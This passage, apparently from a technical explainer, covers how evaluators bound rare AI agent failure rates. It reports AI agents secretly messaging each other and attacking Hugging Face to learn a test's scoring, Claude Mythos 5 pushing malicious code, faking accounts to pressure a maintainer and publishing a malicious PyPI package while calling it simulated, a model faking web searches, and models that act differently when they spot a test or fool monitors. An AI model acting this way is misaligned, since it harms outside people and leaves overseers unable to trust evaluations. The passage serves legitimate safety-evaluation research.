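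A much larger case occurred by accident in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. Some looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages in the folder names of a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim was apparently to find out how the test was scored.

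The incident combined a shared trigger with contagion. The day before the agents started, OpenAI had replaced the software store and erased the messages that earlier agents had left there. Some of the new agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the start, so the tendency to communicate did not depend on the old messages. The attack spread through the new messages. After one agent posted a method for reading files on Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90%.

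METR relied on AI to analyse most of the transcripts, so the exact shares are uncertain. But an evaluator shouldn't count the 700 attackers as 700 independent violations, since most of them joined work that others had begun. Being copies may also have helped the agents cooperate. They often understood very cryptic messages at once, and METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks.

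### Do different models fail independently?

Using several models instead of copies of one could reduce shared failures, but it may not make failures independent. In a similar experiment with human programmers in 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 people to write the same missile-warning program separately and ran a million tests on the results. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

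In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a preliminary check. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different.

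Having three programs vote on each answer still helped. The average number of failures per million fell about threefold, from 387 to 131, and the worst result fell from 10,469 failures to 419. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times per million, a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar shortfall for 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 24% if all five came from one model. Failures coincided most on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what the program had to accept, which are often the ones that matter for rare violations. Even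 so, groups of five programs from one model were right more often than mixed groups (94% against 91%). The strongest models probably supplied more of the same-model groups, so replacing a good model with a weaker one for variety can make the result worse.

Answers to exam-style questions show the same pattern. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also estimated how differently the models write by compressing their answers to unrelated questions. The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 on shared errors, while the most different pairs scored 0.086, about half as much but still above chance.

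Researchers disagree about whether better models fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. In the financial study, two highly capable models from different companies were more strongly correlated than two weak models from the same company. The difference may come from the tasks, since market decisions often lack the definite answers that programming problems have. In either case, the fact that two models come from different companies is poor evidence that they fail independently.

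### When different models or staggered updates help

Different models can share the work or check one another. Suppose a company splits its traffic evenly between two models, each of which independently has a bad day once in a million days. A bad day becomes twice as likely but affects only half the copies, so the average number of failures stays the same. The chance that all the copies fail on one day falls to one in a trillion. Splitting the traffic doesn't protect against a trigger that affects both models, such as wording that deceives them both.

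A checker can lower the average itself, but its benefit depends on which requests it finds hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from earlier work on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the agent makes an error on a particular request, and t the chance that the checker would miss it. Averaged over all requests, the probability that an error gets through is

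average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

Suppose 1% of refund requests are hard. On these, the agent sends money to the wrong person 10% of the time and the checker misses 10% of such errors, while neither fails on the other 99%. Each has an average failure rate of one in 1,000, as in the earlier payment checker example, but the rate of wrong payments is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. That is 1,000 wrong payments a day instead of the ten we would expect from multiplying the averages, even though the agent and the checker fail independently on any particular request.

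Ghanem points out that a checker from another company has often been trained on much the same data, so the same requests may be hard for it. A different kind of check can do better. For example, a simple rule that compares the recipient's account with the one that made the purchase would stop a payment to the wrong account, however confusing the request was. But such a rule covers only the faults it was written for, so this one would not catch a refund of the wrong amount.

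Staggered updates help when a new fault appears soon after release and somebody is watching for it. Suppose an update raises V to 0.01. If every copy receives it at once and the company takes a day to notice, there will be about 100,000 violations. If only 1% of traffic goes to the new version on the first day, there will be about 1,000, and the company can stop the release. If nobody checks the early results, staggering merely delays most of the violations.

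The trial also has to include enough episodes and last long enough to reveal the fault. An update that raises V to one in a million would probably cause no violations in the first 100,000 episodes, and would then cause about ten a day across the whole service. A fault that appears only at the end of the month would go undetected in a trial during the first week and later affect every copy on the same day. Keeping some copies on the old version would protect them unless that version had the same fault.

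Neither method reliably stops contagion. In the July incident, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and both models took part in the attack. A model that resists bad examples, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments, could slow the spread. A company can also reduce R directly by limiting what its agents can read from and write to one another. OpenAI had intended to impose such limits, so the isolation itself needs testing with many agents running at once.

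## What if deployment differs from the test?

A clean test of i.i.d. episodes supports only the claim that, with confidence 1 − β, V is at most ε for new episodes from the distribution the evaluator sampled. If the company's requests come from another distribution, the arithmetic is still correct, but the bound doesn't cover those requests. For example, an evaluator who tests each agent alone learns little about agents that read one another's messages, because those episodes come from a different distribution.

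Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries have the same distribution, and they list a difference between the two as a separate reason why tests miss failures. They note that a trial release to real users would reduce the difference but would not account for changes over time. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues generated random prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model and estimated how often these prompts led to extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied considerably with the choice of second model, so the researchers offer their probabilities as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

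### Two corrections

Suppose requests come in different kinds, and the agent mishandles kind x with probability f(x). If kind x makes up a share p(x) of the test and q(x) of deployment, then V is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all kinds. The violation probability in deployment, V′, is the sum of q(x)f(x), so

V′ − V = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) f(x).

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest if the agent always fails on the kinds that are more common in deployment and never fails on the others. The sum is then just the total of q(x) − p(x) over the kinds that became more common. That total is the *total variation distance*, D, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Therefore

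V′ ≤ V + D.

If 1% of the refund requests are of kinds that the test never included, and nothing else changes, D is 0.01. The limit rises from 0.03% to 1.03%, or 103,000 violations a day. This limit is pessimistic because it counts every new kind of request as a violation, but the evaluator has no evidence for a lower one.

The other correction uses ratios. If no kind of request is more than r times as common in deployment as in the test, then q(x) ≤ r p(x) for every kind, and adding up gives

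V′ ≤ rV.

If fraudsters send 1% of the test requests and 5% of the real ones, r is 5 and the limit becomes 0.15%. The additive correction would give 4.03%. The ratio correction gives no limit if deployment includes a kind of episode that never occurs in the test, since r is then infinite. If a share h of deployment episodes is of untested kinds and the ratio r covers the rest, combining the two corrections shows that V′ is at most rV + h.

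An evaluator can keep r small by choosing the mix of test requests. If half are fraudulent and half are ordinary, neither group can be more than twice as common in deployment as in the test, so a test of 10,000 episodes with no failures supports a limit of 0.06% on the failure rate for any mix of the two. But r has to cover every variety of fraud, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold if deployment includes a new trick that wasn't in the test.

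Running more episodes of the same test cannot reduce violations on kinds of request that the test leaves out. Suppose one real request in 10,000 is of an untested kind, and the agent mishandles 10% of these. Then V′ is at least 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, or 100 violations a day, even if the agent never fails on the kinds of request in the test. To claim a limit of 10⁻⁶, the evaluator would need evidence from outside the test that untested kinds are at least ten times rarer, or that the agent handles them better.

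### Drift in ordinary use

Requests change even if nobody is trying to break the agent. An agent tested in October will get requests about unwanted Christmas presents in January, and a postal strike can bring a week of complaints about missing parcels. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The rate of a typical kind varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in what users asked can't account for all of the variation.

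The paper's main subject is *deployment simulation*, which brings the test closer to real use. Researchers at OpenAI draw recent ChatGPT conversations at random and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grading program counts the misbehaviour in these replies to produce the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same program on the new model's real replies to check the forecast.

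OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

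The simulation was less useful when little changed from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

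To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The users' requests then matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Drift in users' requests from one release to the next therefore had a modest effect on these 20 rates.

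The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of older chats from 2023 and 2024, and got similar results, though the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An evaluator without access to a company's records could accept that error. But it was measured only for chat, and for misbehaviour that somebody already knew to look for. Williams and colleagues caution that the result doesn't cover a sudden change such as a new tool. Their sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data, so the study didn't test for failures confined to those groups.

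Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their replies may involve actions. Letting an unreleased refund agent make real payments could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past responses. A program then had to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. It wrongly chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the extra material, the program was wrong 11.6% of the time.

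OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handled three billion messages a day in August 2025, so behaviour at that rate would still occur 15,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

A new kind of misbehaviour has to appear more than once before an audit finds it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real replies. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would occur 20 times on average and has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one could be as much as 5%. So even an audit that works as assumed could miss a new misbehaviour that ChatGPT produces more than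 80,000 times a day.

### Users who search for failures

A random draw is a reasonable model of customers who don't care whether the agent makes mistakes, but not of fraudsters, who want it to make them. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always persuades the agent to pay the wrong account. For wordings drawn at random, V is 0.0001. A fraudster who tries the wordings one by one will find the one that works after about 5,000 attempts on average, and one who learns from the agent's refusals would probably find it much sooner. After that, the fraudster will succeed every time and can sell the wording to others.

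Retrying also changes the mix of requests. Suppose that when the test is run, 1,000 fraudsters each send one of the ten million daily requests, and the test sample has the same proportion of fraud. If each fraudster then sends 1,000 requests a day, fraud grows from 0.01% of traffic to about 9%, so r is about 900 and the ratio correction raises the limit from 0.03% to 27%. The additive correction gives a lower limit here, 9.1%, but that still allows a million violations a day.

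Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts of misuse to attackers who do not adapt. Automated searches for failures do adapt, but Eshra and colleagues point out that they show where and how a model fails without showing how likely it is to fail, because their inputs no longer follow the original distribution. A thousand failures found this way might all depend on wordings that no real customer would use.

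An evaluator can get a guarantee against persistent attackers by counting a whole campaign as one episode. For example, the evaluator could recruit 299 testers at random from a pool of skilled people and give each a week and 1,000 attempts. If none succeeds, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of testers from that pool would succeed under the same conditions. This accounts for retries and learning because they happen within the episode.

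The claim is still weak. Among 1,000 fraudsters, a 1% success rate means ten successes, and one may be enough if the fraudsters talk to each other. Real criminals may also be more skilled or more patient than the recruits, though the company can partly counter patience by limiting each customer's attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, so the same request may have a different f(x). Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or a real user. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. It labelled simulated deployment as a test about as rarely, at 5.1%, which is the best argument for building tests out of real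 conversations.

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 behaves as its developers intend, it wrote about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

In the worst case, a clean test is almost worthless because the system can tell it is being tested. Suppose the refund agent recognises every test, is careful whenever it thinks it is in one, and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. The limit of 0.0003 then applies only to that 5%, and the test provides no evidence about the other 95%. If the agent mishandled one in 1,000 of those, it would commit 9,500 violations a day. Running more test episodes or choosing a smaller β would not reveal them.

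Models can also make the reverse mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, while calling the people involved "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. This 21% rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary use because, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters switched off.

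Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. Long-running agents periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once it included about four, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would do real harm and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it went on attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

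Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who only asked them questions would have recorded far fewer violations than one who watched them work. For a guarantee, questions about an action and opportunities to take it are different kinds of episode, so a clean record on one puts no limit on the violation rate for the other.

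Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through simulated exercises based on 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers can't say how much of the apparent improvement in Anthropic's models would carry over to real use, because the newer ones were much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would in real use, because it concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

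Anthropic had reported in September 2026 on four similar incidents in tests built by an outside partner. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The original model seems to have interpreted the outputs in whatever way allowed it to continue.

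In Anthropic's own simulated replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. AISI's rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The teams counted somewhat different actions, and Anthropic's exercise could not be solved within the permitted limits, which gave the models more reason to go beyond them. Still, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differed by factors of about 30 and 100 between the two sets of simulated hacking exercises, much more than the factor of 2.5 in chat.

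Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but it expects other gaps remain and calls building representative tests an open research problem. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated, partly because some models produce such output in real use too. An evaluator who follows this advice will count such episodes as violations. The resulting limit may be too high, but that is safer than a limit that is too low.

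### Violations that the judge misses

So far the evaluator has known a violation on seeing one. Suppose instead that the judge, whether a person or a program, detects only a share s of violations. The test then measures the rate of detected violations, which is sV. A clean test shows that sV is at most ε, so

V ≤ ε/s.

A judge that misses one violation in three has s = 2/3, which raises the refund agent's limit from 0.0003 to 0.00045. If the mix has also changed, with r = 2, the two corrections multiply and the limit becomes 0.0009. False alarms do less damage because they can only make the agent look worse, and somebody can check each flagged episode by hand, whereas missed violations are in the episodes that the judge passed and nobody checks.

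The evaluator has to estimate s, usually by giving the judge some known violations. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives 95% confidence that s is at least about 0.84, so the limit is 0.00036. The evaluator is now making two claims, each with a 5% chance of error, so confidence in the combined result falls to 90%.

This assumes that real violations are as easy to spot as the known ones, and there are reasons to doubt that. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the PyPI attack, because they too accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. For that type of violation, s may be close to zero, in which case ε/s gives no useful limit. Williams and colleagues expect a similar problem if future models reason less openly, because the graders they use often rely on the reasoning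 to detect deception.

Violations can also go undetected because nobody reviews the episode. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. That set contained one of the four incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about transcripts that resemble those four, but the result would have been the same if the first scan had missed a violation or Claude had misread one.

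### Doubt about the argument itself

β covers one kind of error, an unlucky sample. It does not include the chance that the episodes were not independent, that the agent recognised the test or that somebody made a mistake in the code. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised this problem for global catastrophes, to which scientific calculations often assign very low probabilities. When an expert calculates such a probability, *Probing the improbable* argues, the result is really the probability of the event given that the expert's argument is watertight. The full probability is

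P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

If the first term is tiny, the second can easily be larger. The paper's test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues concluded that the risk was higher than officially estimated.

Suppose an evaluator certifies that the refund agent's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶, but there is a 1% chance that some assumption is wrong and the true rate is 10⁻³. That 1% chance adds 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ to the average risk, ten times the certified limit. The table shows the effect of the same chance on other certified limits.

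| Certified limit | Clean episodes needed at 95% confidence | Violations a day at the limit | Average violations a day with the 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 100 | 199 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10 | 110 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 0.01 | 100 |

In the top row, the doubt hardly matters. Going from the third row to the bottom one takes a thousand times as many test episodes but reduces the average by only about a tenth. The evaluator would gain far more by spending some of that effort on checking the assumptions, since halving the doubt in the third row would lower the average by 50 violations a day.

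The 1% is a judgement, but it is not excessive. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, and still found two errors after they had seen the results. One was a faulty calculation in the rival method, and the other was a rate copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured deployment simulation. They disclosed both, and correcting them weakened the evidence that deployment simulation beats the difficult prompts from strong (p = 0.006) to marginal (p = 0.047).

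As with an unknown flaw shared by every copy, the average combines two very different cases. There would probably be about ten violations a day, but there is a 1% chance of 10,000 a day. The company could usually tell which case it was in within hours of release, unless the flawed assumption was the value of s and the judge was missing the violations.

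## Can very small failure rates be estimated with fewer tests?

When violations are rare, an evaluator who only counts them learns little from each episode, because nearly every episode gives the same result. Researchers have tried to learn more by measuring how close each episode came to a violation and using the near misses to estimate how often violations will happen. They have also tried running episodes that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that choice. Both methods are forms of *rare-event estimation* and are older than language models.

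Whether a chatbot fails depends on which prompt a user happens to send and which answer the model happens to generate. V accounts for both sources of randomness. Some of the methods below keep the prompt fixed, so they estimate the probability of failure on that prompt, which may be far from V.

### Extrapolating from near misses

For each test prompt x, Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a model's answer shows some behaviour, which they call the *elicitation probability*. This is the f(x) of the previous section, with each prompt treated as its own kind. A prompt with f(x) = 0.001 will nearly always pass if the evaluator collects only one answer, but it is much more worrying than one with f(x) = 10⁻⁹.

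Their *Gumbel-tail method* first converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln f(x)),

which rises with f(x). They take the ten highest scores and estimate for each one the share S of all prompts that would score higher. For the third highest of 1,000 scores, S is about 3/1,000. They then fit a straight line,

ln S = aψ + b,

and extend it to S = 1/M, where it gives the score that one prompt in M exceeds. Turning that score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of M prompts.

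The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which ln S is close to a straight line for high enough scores.

Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. The top score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in prompts, so one prompt in 100,000 should score above −0.5. The success rate f(x) is about 0.06% for the worst of 100 prompts, 1.1% for the worst of 1,000, and 19% for the worst of 100,000.

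To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 prompts, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

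Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a model it should have held back. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of M answers would be harmful. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

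A model can give the same harmful instructions in many different words, so a single sentence doesn't represent harmful answers well. In a smaller experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Sampling full answers takes far more computation, although an evaluator can stop early on prompts that are clearly not among the worst ten.

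The forecasts are estimates with no confidence level. The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests. To forecast one day of the refund agent's requests from 1,000 test requests, the company would have to extend the line ten times further.

### Newer models and missing kinds of prompt

Jones and colleagues worked with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on eleven newer open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They used real WildChat messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050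 others, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace the error to three sources. The first is chance, since the ten scores from any one sample differ somewhat from their expected values. With ten points and the usual way of estimating S, this tends to make the forecast too high, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is curvature. The forecast will be too low if the scores climb faster than a straight line beyond the test, and too high if they climb more slowly.

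The third source is a kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation with a model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model, and the rest were ordinary attempts to get the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the fitted line described only the ordinary attempts, so fitting it more carefully would not have helped.

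Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. They repeatedly divided a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and trained the model so that the forecast from the test would match the results of the deployment. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about 3 on the toxic messages, where they tried to change the model as little as possible.

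A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. Training without safeguards reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but it raised the highest probability of leaking the password on new prompts from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The safeguards prevented this by blocking changes that would raise the risk on any prompt used in the calculation. The training also has to include the rare kind of prompt, so it can't make a model predictable on attacks that nobody has thought of.

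### Running the likely failures more often

*Importance sampling* is the standard way to run risky episodes more often and correct for it. In the previous section's notation, kind x has a share q(x) of real use and p(x) of the test, so V in real use is Σ q(x) f(x). Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

V = Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × f(x).

This is the average result in the new test if each violation counts as q(x)/p(x) violations instead of one. This ratio is the violation's *weight*.

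Suppose one refund request in 1,000 is disputed, and the agent mishandles 10% of disputed requests and no others, so V is 0.0001. An evaluator who draws 1,000 requests from ordinary traffic has a 90% chance of seeing no violations. If half the test requests are disputed instead, the weights are as follows.

| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Share of the test | Weight of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
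| Disputed | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
| Other | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

The test contains about 500 disputed requests and produces about 50 violations. Each violation counts as 0.002, for a total of 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 episodes gives the correct rate of 0.0001. The standard error is about 14% of that rate. An evaluator who counted violations among ordinary requests would need about 530,000 episodes to be as precise.

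The correction works only if the evaluator knows the ratio q(x)/p(x) and if p(x) is above zero for every kind of request the agent might mishandle.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers and keep the prompt fixed. They build an unsafe version of the model by *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state as it writes. This version gives harmful answers much more often. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

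For a long answer, that ratio is the product of the ratios for each word, so it can vary enormously and make the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues limit this variation by using the unsafe version to write only the beginning of an answer and the original model to finish it, since the original model's words have a ratio of 1. They also blend the two models' word probabilities, and choose the settings using a trial on a tenth of the prompts.

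Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. With 500 answers to a prompt, it could estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000, while direct counting would usually find no failures. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers collected 10,000 answers to each harmful request, or more than three million per model. Importance sampling produced similar estimates for the individual requests with a tenth as many answers.

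Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 directly sampled answers per prompt and excluded prompts that produced no harmful answers in that sample. The comparison therefore supports estimates down to about one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², which nobody could confirm by counting harmful answers.

The estimated failure rate can depend heavily on a prompt's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An evaluator with a very precise estimate for the original wording would still know little about how Phi-4 responds when people ask the same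 question in their own words.

The estimates for 30% of the rewordings also predicted the worst of the other 70% well. But a random split puts rewordings of the same question on both sides, so this tested the method on new wordings, not new kinds of request. The method also requires the model's weights, which most outside evaluators of commercial models do not have.

### Learning which prompts fail

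Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to prompts in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%. They took nine school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. A typical version requires working out how many of a juggler's balls are blue golf balls, given the total and two fractions.

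Failures were concentrated on a few values. On the juggling problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when one of the fractions was 2/7. On another problem, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues find such values with the *cross-entropy method*. They first draw all values equally often, note which ones occur in the failures, and draw those more often in the next round. After ten rounds, they estimate the failure rate with the weights described above. They always draw part of the sample from the original distribution, so no version of the problem has zero probability. The method needs nothing from the model except its answers, but someone has to describe the possible prompts as a template and know the correct answer to each.

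The largest saving over direct sampling was 156-fold, for Gemini on the problem with the area. But with the same settings, the median saving across the 17 combinations of model and problem was about 4.6-fold, and one combination had no saving. Savings were small where failures were more common and more evenly spread.

The 156-fold saving also depended on taking a majority vote of 16 answers to each prompt, which removes random errors and leaves the mistakes the model makes consistently. With a vote of eight answers, the saving on the same problem was less than threefold. A company whose agent acts on its first answer should expect a saving smaller than 156-fold.

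Even so, the results showed differences between models that a normal benchmark would have scored as equally good. On one problem, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At ten million problems a day, gpt-oss-20b would give about 2,500 wrong answers and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 6,100.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

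Kim and colleagues calculate their 99% confidence intervals with an approximation that may fail for small samples. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive limits that hold for any sample size. They use a version of Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far the true average can be from the observed one, given the observed spread and the largest possible value. The Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply because weighted results are not simply 0 or 1.

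A single very large weight would make such a limit useless. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the assurance company's plain account of the same work, explains that the evaluators draw part of the test from normal operating conditions. If that part is half the test, p(x) is at least half of q(x) for every x, so no weight can exceed 2.

The method was tested on a simulated car that has to brake behind another and on a simulated drone that has to stay within a range of heights. A statistical model first estimated the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions from a few runs, and testing then concentrated on the unsafe side. In both cases, the limits on the failure rate were tighter than those from ordinary random testing. DNV points out that such a limit also depends on how well the simulator represents the real system and whether the assumed operating conditions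 are right.

### Approaching a failure in stages

A one-in-10,000 event may be the last of four steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. Measuring four probabilities of 0.1 takes far fewer runs than measuring one of 0.0001. Eshra and colleagues used a method of this kind, RareTrap, to study extremely long and repetitive answers.

The method begins with 1,000 random prompts and sets a first threshold at the length that the longest tenth of the answers exceed. It keeps the 100 prompts that produced those answers and makes small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brings the answer below the threshold. This continues until there are again 1,000 prompts, all with answers above the first threshold. The longest tenth of the new answers set the second threshold, and so on up to the length of interest.

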